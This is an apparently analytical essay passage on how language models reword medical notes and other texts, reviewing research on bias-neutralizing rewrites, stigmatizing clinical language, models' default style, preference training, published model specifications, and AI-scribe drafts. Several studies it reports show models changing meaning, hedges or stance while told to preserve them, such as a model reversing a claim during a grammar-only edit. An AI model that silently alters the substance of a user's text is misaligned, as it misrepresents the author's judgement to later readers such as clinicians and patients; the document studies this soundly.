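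Some of the errors are directly relevant to records. GPT-4 marked a sentence as biased for reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. Its explanation was that "hypocrite" was an opinion stated as a fact, but the sentence correctly attributed the opinion to the advertisement. The constructed note reports the daughter's worry in the same way. A model that flags a loaded word without accounting for the attribution may tone down a statement that was already neutral.

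When Ashkinaze and colleagues asked GPT-4 to correct 200 biased sentences, it removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had removed too. It added or removed about 14 words per sentence, excluding common words like "the", while the editors added or removed about four. The editors mostly deleted words, whereas GPT-4 added more than it removed. In one case the editor deleted only "unfortunately", while GPT-4 rewrote much of the sentence. Telling GPT-4 to change only what was necessary helped, but in the most restrained condition the editors had still kept more than half of the words it removed. It also missed more of the words the editors had deleted, removing only 67% of them.

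The researchers showed 147 crowdworkers an original sentence with two corrections, one by an editor and one by the model, without telling them which was which. The workers picked the model's version as more neutral about 70% of the time, and usually as more fluent too. They were lay readers with a few minutes' training, and they typically got two of three practice questions right. Their preference is therefore weak evidence that the model applied the policy better than the editors did, and stronger evidence that people find this kind of prose neutral.

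The crowdworkers also judged whether each version had removed information. They thought so for 41% of the model's plain rewrites and 40% of the editors'. But the question told them to ignore any change that made the sentence more neutral, so a crowdworker who saw a judgement as bias wouldn't count its removal as a loss.

Wikipedia is also an odd model for a medical record. An encyclopedia's editors shouldn't doubt anyone on their own authority, because they weren't there, whereas a doctor was. One sentence in the study said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" various conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", while GPT-4 wrote "claims to treat" in one version and "provides services" in the other. The researchers thought the model had arguably applied the policy more faithfully than the editor, and that seems right for an encyclopedia. But "claims" is the word that researchers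 on medical records most want to remove, so the same expression of doubt can make an encyclopedia article more neutral and a medical record less so.

Newer work scores the parts of the task separately, which makes the trade-offs easier to see. In *Beyond Similarity*, Sun, Xu and Li (2026) had models rewrite 107 sentences that editors had disputed on Wikipedia's neutrality noticeboard. A language model judged the results, and two people checked 40 of the cases and agreed with its ranking of the methods. Without guidance, a mid-sized model from the Qwen family fixed only 6.5% of the problems. It still scored 4.94 out of 5 for preserving content, because a sentence that is barely changed keeps its content, and a perfect 5 for fluency. Given the policy rules that applied to each sentence, it fixed 64.5% of the problems, but preservation fell to 3.70 and fluency to 3.79. The average of all the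 quality scores hardly changed, rising from 3.58 to 3.71.

DeepSeek-V4, a stronger model, showed the same pattern. It fixed 32.7% of the problems without guidance and 68.2% with the selected rules, while its preservation score fell from 4.70 to 4.13. The scores don't show whether this happened because judgement and content are hard to separate or because a model that edits more makes more careless mistakes.

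One of Sun and colleagues' examples suggests a different idea of neutrality. The sentence called Hamas a "militant organization", and the relevant rule was about stating a disputed description in Wikipedia's own voice. A writer can follow such a rule by naming the source of the description, without finding a milder word. The equivalent for the constructed note would be "The night nurse found her demanding", which keeps the judgement and makes clear whose it is. This often seems better than softening, but it only works if the rewriter knows who made the judgement, and the note doesn't name that person.

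Milder wording can change plain facts, even when there is no judgement to remove. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword statements from scientific papers in various ways while instructing it to preserve their meaning. In the "cautious tone" version of one statement, 13% of participants who "were smokers" became "roughly 13%" who "identified as smokers", which is closer to a self-description than a finding. An exact 46.6% became "approximately 46.6%".

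Four researchers in language processing compared 282 of these rewrites, including some with only one added word, with the originals. They judged 81.8% of the rewrites consistent in meaning, but even with both versions in front of them, they often disagreed about which ones were not. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was only 0.25. Wu and colleagues point out that kappa comes out low when most answers are the same, and another measure that allows for this gave 0.71.

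### Sentence pairs from medical notes

*Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides good test cases. To find out whether stigmatizing language affects models' treatment decisions, the researchers had clinical experts write neutral notes, then swapped in harsher wording. They say this changed only the "subjective linguistic framing" and left objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results the same. The vital signs did stay the same, but in most of the six pairs printed in the paper, something besides the framing differs.

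In one pair, a patient "is insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'", and in the neutral version he "still has 10/10 pain". The neutral version has a better tone, but it no longer shows that the patient said this, so it reads as the writer's own statement about his pain. Clinicians will mostly understand that the patient reported the score, because they know that a pain score can only come from the patient, but a lawyer or a family member might not. The neutral version also loses the word "insisting", which suggests that somebody had questioned the pain before.

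"Says his pain is still 10/10" would have removed the disbelief and still attributed the claim to the patient. So would "reports" or "endorses", which a Columbia Nursing summary of research on maternity notes also gives as preferred language. "Endorses" is an odd choice for notes that patients can read, since outside medicine it usually means "approves of".

In another pair, about the strong opioid painkiller oxycodone, the rewrite changes much more. A patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" becomes one who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". Replacing "frequently" with "sometimes" changes a fact. Changing "overuses" to "requires" moves the cause from the patient's behaviour to the patient's pain, and implies that the prescription is too small. The rewrite also omits that the patient runs out early, which a pharmacist could check against the refill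 dates and which might make a doctor worry about withdrawal before the next refill.

A more careful rewrite would be "Often takes more oxycodone than prescribed and runs out early". That leaves open whether the patient has too much pain or a growing addiction, and the doctor who wrote "overuses" may not have known either. The published neutral version is a guess in the patient's favour, though it may well be the fairer guess.

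The remaining pairs go wrong in different ways, or hardly at all:

- "Poor effort" in a test of joint movement becomes movement "limited by discomfort". These are rival explanations of the same observation. A neutral sentence would give the angle at which the patient stopped, and perhaps what the patient said about it.
- A man who "is narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently" (the ED is the emergency department) becomes a man with 8–10 pain crises a year who typically needs opioids for them. The number and the crises appear only in the neutral version, so nobody could have produced it by rewording the harsh one.
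- A patient who "has decided he has fibromyalgia" after a Google search becomes one who "believes he may have" it after his own research. The patient was certain, and now he isn't.
- "Intermittently noncompliant" with diuretics, because of "trouble" getting to the pharmacy, becomes "has not been able to consistently take" them because of difficulties getting there. This is the cleanest of the six. The frequency and the reason both survive, and what goes is the blame and the sarcastic quotation marks, though the neutral writer does accept the patient's excuse.

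In fairness, Huang and colleagues wrote the neutral notes first and never presented them as rewrites of the harsh ones. Their notes also had to sound real, and real stigmatizing language is seldom a matter of tone alone. But the differences in content limit what an experiment with such pairs can prove, because a doctor or a model might reasonably treat a patient who frequently runs out of oxycodone differently from one who sometimes needs a little more. The pairs would also make risky training examples for a rewriting tool, which could learn to replace "frequently" with "sometimes" when it should change only the tone.

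### Finding the wording and repairing it

A model asked to neutralize a whole note must first identify which passages need rewording. The evidence suggests that models may not do this well, though much of it comes from small or old models.

Xavier and colleagues tested whether two small versions of Llama, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers, could detect stigmatizing language in 3,643 notes, about half of which contained it. The best setup, which included a few labelled examples, was right 70.2% of the time. It caught 94.1% of the stigmatizing notes but also flagged more than half of the acceptable ones. Without examples, the models tended to miss stigmatizing language instead. The smaller one caught just 2% of the stigmatizing notes, so its overall accuracy of about 52% was hardly better than calling every note acceptable. False alarms were most common in long, dense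 notes about complicated illnesses, where the models mistook ordinary descriptions of severity for criticism, and a rewriting tool that made the same mistake would tone down medical information.

Specialised training works much better, but only on notes like those the model was trained on. Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, collected passages around 55 suspect words and had three clinicians label each passage as stigmatizing, neutral or "privileging" (favourable to the patient). A small model trained on maternity notes from a New York hospital system reached an F1 of 0.96 on other notes from the same system, beating much larger models that were given only instructions. Its F1 was below 0.70 on notes from a Boston hospital, which covered many specialties.

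Landi and colleagues attribute the drop partly to the words, since a term with a clinical meaning in one specialty can be an insult in another. This would not surprise philosophers who think thick terms can't be separated into description and judgement. If the judgement in a word depends on who is using it and about whom, a list of words made for one setting will not work well in others. It may also be unclear which list to use. At the 2025 symposium of the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), Yiliang Zhou and colleagues reported finding four published lists of stigmatizing terms in healthcare. The lists were only moderately similar in meaning, and none was an accepted standard.

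A sentence may stigmatize a patient without containing any stigmatizing term. Haldar, Bear Don't Walk and Akter (2025), in *From Context to Care*, give the example of a note that a patient discussed using tobacco in cultural ceremonies and was advised about the dangers of smoking. They suggest that the note could stigmatize both her beliefs and the practice. They may be right, but it is hard to see how a neutral rewrite would help, because any offence lies in the medical advice, and a record has to show what advice the patient received. The researchers also argue that there is no single correct form of destigmatized language, because communities, and people within them, disagree about which words are respectful. If so, the instruction "make this neutral" has no single right answer, even apart from questions about the facts.

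The best evidence that models can repair stigmatizing language comes from Zhihong Zhang and colleagues at Columbia University, who tested ChatGPT-4o on 140 notes about women admitted to give birth at two large urban hospitals. The notes averaged two instances of stigmatizing language each. ChatGPT found about half of them, according to Columbia Nursing, and did better with doubt markers than with most other kinds. Its rewrites scored between 2.7 and 3.0 out of 3. AMIA's *Poor Detection, Strong Rephrasing* (2025) gives separate scores for removing the stigma, for clarity, and for faithfulness to the original.

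ChatGPT was much better at rewording stigmatizing passages than at finding them. Only 41% of the passages it flagged were stigmatizing, and it occasionally hallucinated. If it found about 140 of roughly 280 instances, it would have raised around 200 false alarms, or more than one per note. A doctor who picks out a phrase and asks for a better one would get the good rewrites and avoid most of these errors. Pasting in the whole note would also produce false alarms, which might lead the doctor to change wording that was fine.

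The rewriting scores are good and support using models for this task, but an average of 2.7 out of 3 still leaves room for problems. It could mean that 30% of the rewrites lost one point or that 15% lost two, and a tool with fewer but larger errors would be quite different to work with.

Neither Columbia Nursing nor the AMIA abstract names the raters or gives their profession, and the faithfulness scores could depend on who they were. If ChatGPT changes "claims" to "reports" in the constructed note, a rater who regards the doubt as bias will give the new sentence 3 out of 3 for faithfulness because every fact is still there, but an emergency doctor deciding whether to order a scan might give it a 1 because the doubt is gone.

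## The default writing style of language models and the values in it

A request to make a note "clearer" or "more professional" leaves most of the wording to the model, which writes in its default style, also called its house style or default register. Most chatbot users would recognise this style, and researchers have measured several of its features, though mostly in essays, personal stories and social media posts rather than medical notes.

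### What models change when they rewrite

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrite 300 personal stories three times, with a different instruction each time. The instructions were to improve the story while preserving its meaning, to improve it while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone, and simply to rewrite it.

When asked to improve the stories, all three models changed all 13 features that van Nuenen measured, and they changed each one in the same direction. On average, contractions such as "can't" fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. Words became longer and more varied, and commas increased by two thirds. The share of stories containing a dash rose from 26% to 72%. Simply asking the models to rewrite the stories had almost the same effects, so the style doesn't depend on asking for better prose.

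In one story, a teenager writes "I can't stop crying" just after a break-up. GPT-5.4 changed this to "I cannot stop crying" and split the breathless sentences around it into tidy ones. The facts are the same, but the writer sounds calmer. The same change to a patient's words in a psychiatric note would be misleading.

The models also changed how narrators related to their own stories. Verbs of action and perception became less common, and phrases such as "looking back" became more common. Abstract nouns such as "situation" and "realization" increased, while words that give reasons, such as "because" and "therefore", decreased. The effects were small to medium, between about 0.3 and 0.6 standard deviations. The drop in "because" seems the most worrying change for records. If "She stopped her tablets because they made her faint" becomes "She experienced difficulties with her medication", the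 next doctor can't tell what to change.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the changes by about a third on average. It almost eliminated the loss of action verbs, but the models still removed words like "because". Van Nuenen suggests that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. The instruction could also backfire. One writer had felt "the purest form of happiness" after cheering up a stranger online. Claude, asked to preserve that writer's voice, added that the feeling was "not proud, not accomplished", a distinction the writer hadn't made in that passage.

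These percentages probably don't carry over to medical notes, because notes are terse and many of their sentences have no pronoun to remove. Models cut contractions heavily in transcripts of speech but slightly increased them in stories that were already formal, which suggests that they move texts toward a common register. They might therefore make a terse note longer and smoother.

### Essays that lost their opinions

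A change of style matters more if it also changes what the writer concludes. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 of them to a group that could use a chatbot, GPT-4o mini, however they liked. Twelve of the 55 declined to let it write any of their essay. The researchers counted the 28 people who had the chatbot generate less than 40% of their text as light users, and the other 27 as heavy users.

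The proportion of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy chatbot users than among people with no chatbot. This is a relative difference, so it could mean 34% compared with 20%, or 51% compared with 30%. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the essays as neutral or not.

Random assignment doesn't make this comparison fair, because the participants chose how much to use the chatbot. People with no firm view about money may have been more willing to let the chatbot write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 people with the other 45 would avoid this problem, although the people who barely used the chatbot would dilute any effect. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without a chatbot rated theirs, which is some evidence that the model contributed. But they were about as satisfied with the result,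 so a professional's satisfaction with a reworded note may be a poor check on whether it still says what they think.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment that is closer to rewording a finished note. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after getting feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku.

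The students' own revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. When given a general instruction to revise, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%. When told to make only minimal edits, they still cut pronouns by 31–56% and increased adjectives by 40–87%.

The models also changed the meaning of text when they were supposed to correct only the grammar. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars "do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready". In Claude Haiku's version, "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", and America is not ready "until we can implement them efficiently". Haiku reversed the comparison, so it now contradicts the conclusion that follows it. Haiku also removed the hedge "perhaps" and added an ending that implies the cars will come eventually.

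The expert feedback often concerned content, so it could conflict with an instruction to fix only the grammar when a model was given both. That conflict may explain some of the changes, but it can't be the main explanation, because the models generally drifted further without the feedback.

It is less clear how often the meaning changed. Abdulhai and colleagues converted the essays into numerical representations of their meaning and found that the models moved the essays in a shared direction, into a region that contained no human-written essays. Van Nuenen used the same kind of representation and found that stories and their rewrites scored between 0.84 and 0.90 for similarity, where 1 is identical, and concluded that the models had mainly changed the form. Neither result settles the question, because such representations mix wording with meaning. A shift can be largely stylistic, and a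 rewrite that reverses one conclusion can still score high. The grammar example is more convincing than either result, but the researchers picked it as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

### A neutral position and a flat tone

The same edits to the self-driving essays increased positive words by 37–54% and negative words by 24–38%. (According to the paper's introduction, both roughly doubled, but its own results don't support this.) The increase seems odd given the finding that heavy chatbot users took sides less often, since one might expect a model with a measured style to use fewer emotional words.

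The two findings are compatible because a text's position is separate from its tone. For example, "Money can bring joy and relief, but also anxiety and envy" takes no side but contains four emotional words, while "Money makes no difference" takes a side in a flat tone.

The findings also come from different tasks. A chatbot had largely written the neutral essays, while the emotional words appeared in essays that models had edited. Those edits didn't reliably make the essays neutral. Abdulhai and colleagues found that they tended to move the essays toward supporting self-driving cars. One student's essay began with a woman killed in Arizona "at the hands of a self-driving Uber", set out both sides, and favoured the cars. GPT-5 mini changed the opening to a "fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber" and called continued deployment "the responsible course". The new opening keeps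 the grim word "fatal" but leaves out the woman and no longer describes the car as killing her. The edited essay supports the cars more firmly, in a cooler tone.

Part of the increase in emotional words may also come from how the researchers measured it. They counted emotional words as a proportion of the text, which rises when a model removes pronouns and words like "the", even if the number of emotional words stays the same.

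Huber and Niklaus (2025), in *CLEAR*, got a different result with some of the same student essays. They asked several open models to improve argumentative texts and scored each text's overall sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). With the strongest model, a version of Llama 3.1, the average fell from 0.132 to 0.114. They describe this as a move toward a more neutral tone, but the change is tiny, and because the original texts were mildly positive, becoming more neutral would look the same as becoming more negative. The short German texts in the study, however, became clearly more positive.

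A net score like this one can stay the same while both kinds of emotional word increase, since they cancel out. So the two studies don't contradict each other, though the simpler explanation for their different results may be that they tested different models. Huber and Niklaus read ten rewritten texts from each of their collections and concluded that the models hadn't significantly changed the meaning. Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewritten one 79% of the time.

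The distinction matters for records because "make this neutral" could mean a neutral tone or a neutral position. In the constructed note about the woman who fell, "Not safe to go home alone" has a flat tone and takes a firm position. A doctor who asks for a neutral tone would want to keep that sentence as it is, but a model aiming for a neutral position might replace it with a list of considerations for and against discharge.

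### Posts that moved despite instructions to preserve them

The best evidence that a model's rewrites lean in particular directions comes from a study at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Hasso Plattner Institute. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models from five families short texts written by people on contested topics such as abortion, gun control and feminism. They asked the models to turn an argument into a social media post or improve an existing post, and explicitly told them to preserve the original voice and meaning.

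The researchers scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). Five programs compared the text with typical human-written texts on each side, and each estimated how likely it was to be in favour. The score was a weighted average of these estimates. The bias of a rewrite was its score minus the original's score.

When Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, improved posts from Twitter, it shifted their average stance toward "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted the average toward "against". The other models followed a similar pattern, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear bias. If the models had only made every post clearer, posts in favour would have moved up, posts against would have moved down, and the average would have stayed roughly the same.

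Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), in *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, summarise this by saying that models "consistently changed the direction" of posts. That wording is a little strong, because the main analysis excluded rewrites that switched sides. It measured only changes within a side, such as making a lukewarm supporter sound keen or a firm opponent sound less firm. The researchers got similar results when they included the rewrites that switched sides.

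The scores also measure how closely a text resembles others on its side, and the researchers did not ask readers whether the rewritten posts seemed more or less committed. If supporters of a cause write in a style closer to the models' own, a purely stylistic change could raise the score. The researchers did check that the scores responded to opinion. When they told the models to adopt a conservative viewpoint, for example, the bias in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed.

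Tsirtsis and colleagues then asked what happens when many people communicate through the same model. In the simplest version of their mathematics, a rewrite moves an opinion part of the way toward a fixed point:

y = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

Here x is the opinion in the original text, y is the opinion in the rewrite, and ν is the position that the model would leave unchanged. The number m, between 0 and 1, is the share of the original that survives. Each person in the simulated network holds on to their first opinion with a weight λ and takes the rest from the reworded posts of the people they follow. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly balanced, the average opinion eventually moves by the following multiple of the bias in a single round of rewriting:

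(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

With λ = 0.3 and m = 0.9, this comes to 0.70/0.37, or about 1.9. In simulations on a map of real Twitter connections, with 60% of users letting Gemma edit their posts, the eventual shift was up to 8.9 times the initial bias. Because the opinions were simulated, these results show how a small bias could grow but are not evidence that it has.

The first equation also applies to a text that passes through a language model repeatedly, although doctors don't form their views of a patient the way Twitter users do in this model. An example is a note that someone rewords, a colleague copies and a summarising tool condenses. If each pass kept 90% of the distance between the judgement and ν, less than half of the original distance would remain after seven passes (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). The 90% is only an example, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for medical records.

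### Where the style comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text in every register, from court judgments to football chat. Companies then train it further to answer requests, which narrows the range of registers it uses. In instruction tuning, they train it on example requests paired with good answers, and it picks up the style of the people who wrote those answers.

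In preference training, raters compare two answers to the same request. The company trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score r. The standard formula for the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The company then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose that raters prefer the more polished of two answers 55% of the time. The reward model will then score the polished answer about 0.2 points higher. If the penalty is light, the language model can learn to write polished answers nearly all the time, because the training does not require it to write less polished ones 45% of the time.

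Abdulhai and colleagues suspect that preference training explains much of what they found. They compare the result to clickbait, since a text that most people find convincing tends to be both more emotional and more analytical. This explanation fits the preference for rewritten texts in Huber and Niklaus's study and the finding that crowdworkers usually preferred GPT-4's neutral sentences to those of Wikipedia's editors. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that models from different companies behave alike because they learned from much of the same internet text. Both explanations could be right, but van Nuenen points out that comparing originals with rewrites can't show which stage of training is responsible.

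Developers also train their models with documents that describe how the models should behave. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, explains that a model needs defaults because requests leave so much open, and gives a neutral political stance as an example (OpenAI, 2025). Context can override many of the Model Spec's style rules without an explicit instruction, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate will get swearing. In its announcement of that version, OpenAI described "defaulting to objectivity" along with a default style that is "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The same combination of a neutral position and a positive tone seems puzzling in the measurements.

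The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" as one of three goals (OpenAI, 2025). That goal gives OpenAI a reason to prefer a style that offends nobody, though this is an inference and the document doesn't present its style rules that way.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reproduces the company's announcements, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, among them faithfulness to human intent, and retired most of its detailed guidance on style. The models will still have a default style, but more of it will come from training and general principles, and less from rules that outsiders can read.

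Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for the Claude models. The January 2026 version calls for neutral rather than loaded terminology in a passage on treating different political and moral views fairly. It also says that someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want substantive changes to the content. This second rule is close to what a doctor needs, but the first is harder to apply to a medical record, because replacing loaded terms such as "claims" and "noncompliant" can be a substantive change. The two rules can therefore conflict.

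What counts as neutral is open to dispute. The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* reports that Anthropic's training rewards answers the company regards as neutral, including remarks about "the importance of traditional values and institutions". The Decoder sees this as an adjustment to the current political mood in the United States. Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to be seen as either conservative or liberal. If so, its idea of neutrality partly depends on where conservatives and liberals stand at the time.

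Models don't always follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published documents, using other models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1 with OpenAI's 79% of the time. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

A single written instruction can still have a large effect. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature of the social network X that uses the Grok model to explain posts, and ran it on 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's statements supported the post's position and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, a majority supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The imbalance largely depended on an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives.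 Without that guideline, there was no statistically significant bias in either direction. The guideline doesn't mention abortion, so whoever wrote it may not have foreseen the effect.

### Is a default style a choice of values?

These findings support a broader argument that setting a language model's default register is a choice about values, even if everyone involved thinks of it as a choice about style. Every register makes some judgements easier to express than others, and AI companies apply one default register to a huge amount of writing by people who never chose it.

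The claim about registers is right as a tendency. A style with few first-person pronouns makes it awkward to write "I don't believe her" and much easier to write "Her account may be unreliable", which makes the doubt sound like a property of the account. But a doctor can still write "In my opinion, her account is unreliable" in formal prose.

The doctor's own style has biases too. Hurried, blunt notes make it easy to dismiss someone in three words, as the constructed note does with "Difficult and demanding". A model's default style replaces those biases with different ones, which could well be kinder to patients.

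Some of the best evidence that models judge differently from people comes from scientific peer review. Abdulhai and colleagues studied reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference. The conference forbids reviewers from generating reviews with AI, but detection software identified about a fifth of the reviews as AI-generated. The researchers compared one review by a person with one by a model for each of about 9,000 papers.

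The models gave an average score of 4.43 and the people gave 4.13. The paper's abstract calls this "a full point higher", but the difference is 0.3. The reasons differed more than the scores. Models were 136% more likely than people to comment on whether other researchers could reproduce the work, and 84% more likely to comment on whether it would scale up. People were 58% more likely to criticise a paper as unclear and 32% more likely to discuss its relevance.

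Each pair of reviews concerned the same paper, so the difference can't be due to better papers. However, reviewers who break the rules might give different instructions or have different interests. These reviewers also let the model make the judgement, whereas a doctor who asks a model for better wording supplies the judgement. The reviews therefore show that a model has default criteria as well as a default style, but they are weaker evidence that the style alone would change a judgement somebody else had made.

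According to Abdulhai and colleagues, over a billion people use language models each week. They and others tested models from competing companies and found that the models changed texts in similar ways. The biases are therefore more likely to accumulate across a patient's records than if every hospital's software had a different style, which might let them partly cancel out.

Users have some choice about the style. They can ask for a different one, and the 12 people who wouldn't let the chatbot write their essay chose to do without it. But asking a model to preserve the author's voice only partly works, and many users won't know that they can ask for a different style. Developers also change the defaults without involving users. According to Releasebot, on the day OpenAI revised its Model Spec, it made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on free and cheaper plans, but didn't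 change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. Two social workers could have made the same request that afternoon and got different tones depending on their plans. Tsirtsis and colleagues find it unclear whether the European Union's AI Act requires developers to test for directional biases in rewriting or disclose them.

The conclusion that a default is a value choice could mean that the default affects which values come through in people's writing, or that somebody decided it should. The evidence for the first is fairly good, but the second is often doubtful. In the Oxford study, the models' answers to direct questions about atheism were positive, yet their edits tended to shift posts against it. It seems unlikely that several companies independently decided to tone down atheists' tweets.

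OpenAI says it doesn't make the second kind of choice. In March 2026, it explained that its models should generally follow the instructions of developers and users, even when some people would disagree with the result, because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom" and doesn't want to be "adjudicating morality". This policy is reasonable when a request says what the user wants, but it gives little help with a request like "make this more professional", because the user hasn't said which judgements to keep and the model has to write something.

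A company can become responsible for effects it did not intend. Once researchers have measured a bias and the company has a practical way to reduce it, keeping the default is a decision. The argument holds in that limited sense, and it applies equally to a hospital that buys a rewriting tool after reading the research.

### Institutions already tell staff how to write

A hospital manager might reply that institutions already shape how their staff write. Hospitals have templates and lists of preferred words, and courts expect a certain kind of report from social workers. New staff learn to write "reports" instead of "claims", whatever they think of the patient. Some of these styles carry values that nobody examined, as with the stigmatizing terms in billing codes and dropdown menus. If an institution may impose a style on its staff, it's hard to see why it shouldn't be allowed to do so through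 a language model.

Institutions already shaped how professionals wrote before chatbots arrived, but this is a weaker defence of a model's default style, because the institution usually didn't write that default and may not know what it contains. A hospital's own conventions are at least local and fairly stable. Clinicians learn that "endorses" means the patient said yes to a question, so they know how to read it. Nobody teaches them how a particular version of a model tends to use "because" or "perhaps", and that may change with the next update.

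It also matters whether the rules are applied during or after writing. A doctor who writes within a hospital's rules knows what she thinks and looks for a permitted way to say it. If the rules forbid "claims", she can write "Says she did not hit her head, but has a fresh bruise on her temple". A model that applies the rules afterwards has no information about the bruise unless it's in the note.

A hospital could have the model write in the hospital's own style by giving it a style guide and telling it not to change hedges, reasons or professional assessments. The Grok experiment suggests that even one sentence of instruction can change a model's output considerably, but van Nuenen's results suggest that instructions to preserve something only partly work. The hospital would have to compare rewrites with originals from its own wards to find out how well its instructions work.

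Asking a model for its opinions does not reliably show how it will edit. Across models and topics, Tsirtsis and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (r = 0.41) between the view a model expressed and the direction in which it edited. A model that gives a fair answer about patients who need opioids may still edit those patients' notes in one direction.

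## When the judgement disappears from the record

A judgement has been removed if an earlier version of a text contained it and someone who reads only the new version can't tell that anyone made it. The earlier version may be a written note or, for an ambient scribe, what people said in the consultation. If a doctor doubted a patient but never wrote or said so, the doubt's absence from the record doesn't count as removal.

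Shortening a judgement doesn't remove it if the meaning survives. "Unsafe home alone" has half as many words as "Not safe to go home alone" and gives the next team the same judgement. When a summary lacks a judgement, a reader can tell whether it was lost to space or tone by checking whether the plain facts nearby were kept. If a model cuts a page to three lines and drops both the doctor's doubt and the detail about the kitchen floor, lack of space is a good enough explanation. But if the new note is as long as the original and still mentions the kitchen floor but not the doubt, the rewording removed the doubt.

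### Which deletions matter

In the constructed note about the 74-year-old woman who fell, deleting "Difficult and demanding with staff, as always" would mostly help her, because the next nurse would meet her without having read a warning. It would also remove a little useful information, since irritability after a blow to the head can be a symptom and "as always" indicates that hers isn't new. A doctor who thought this mattered could write that her behaviour hasn't changed since her last visit.

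Deleting "Fall likely due to the drop in blood pressure" would do less harm than deleting "Not safe to go home alone". The note would still record that the upper figure fell by 29 points when she stood up, and most doctors would draw the conclusion for themselves. They couldn't work out the second judgement, because the writer may have based it on how she walked to the toilet or on the stairs in her house, and the note mentions neither. Without that sentence, a discharge team would see a woman whose fall had a treatable cause, and might send her home. The daughter's worry is equally hard to reconstruct, since nothing else in the note describes how her mother has been living.

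The doubt in "Claims she did not hit her head" is a harder case. Researchers worry about doubt markers largely because disbelief can lead to less care, for example when a doctor doesn't believe a patient is in pain. But this patient is denying an injury, so a reader who shares the doubt is more likely to order a scan. A rule that always removed doubt markers would help some patients and endanger others.

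### What clinicians change in AI drafts

The University of California, Irvine, has some of the most detailed data on what clinicians add to and remove from AI-written notes. From late 2023 to mid-2025, its health system piloted two commercial ambient scribes in outpatient clinics, and researchers could compare each AI draft with the version the clinician signed. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) searched 66,297 pairs of note sections for 251 terms that earlier work had listed as stigmatizing.

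At least one listed term appeared in 21.4% of the drafts and 24.0% of the final versions. Clinicians added a listed term to 4,074 sections whose drafts had none, and removed every listed term from 2,371 sections. Zhou and colleagues conclude that clinicians' editing can be a net source of stigmatizing language. This would be a problem for hospitals that rely on clinicians to catch a scribe's mistakes.

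However, the result depends heavily on the list of terms. "Control" accounts for 6,935 of the 19,877 matches in the drafts, more than a third, and most of these are presumably about blood pressure, diabetes or contraception. Another 1,507 matches are for "failure", which also appears in diagnoses such as heart failure. Even "non-alcoholic", which usually describes a liver disease, is among the 30 most common terms. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that counting individual terms doesn't capture their context.

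| Term | Mentions in AI drafts | Mentions in final versions |
|---|---|---|
| control | 6,935 | 6,404 |
| believes | 3,440 | 3,251 |
| failure | 1,507 | 1,663 |
| declined | 1,222 | 1,639 |
| states | 360 | 1,674 |
| apparently | 38 or fewer | 1,148 |
| refused | 38 or fewer | 167 |
| All 251 terms | 19,877 | 23,116 |

The final versions contain 3,239 more matches than the drafts, and "states" and "apparently" account for about three quarters of that increase. "States" is an odd word to count as stigmatizing, because researchers working on maternity notes recommend it as a respectful verb.

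"Apparently" ranks second among the terms that clinicians added, though it isn't among the 30 most common terms in the drafts, the last of which appears 38 times. Some of these additions may express disbelief, but a doctor might also write "apparently had a stroke in 2019" because another hospital never sent its records.

Clearly disparaging language was rare. Clinicians added "unreliable" 13 times, "adamant" 12 times and "poor historian" 11 times. They removed "demanding" 25 times and "unpleasant" 20 times, though "demanding" could have described a job and "unpleasant" a taste, rather than a patient.

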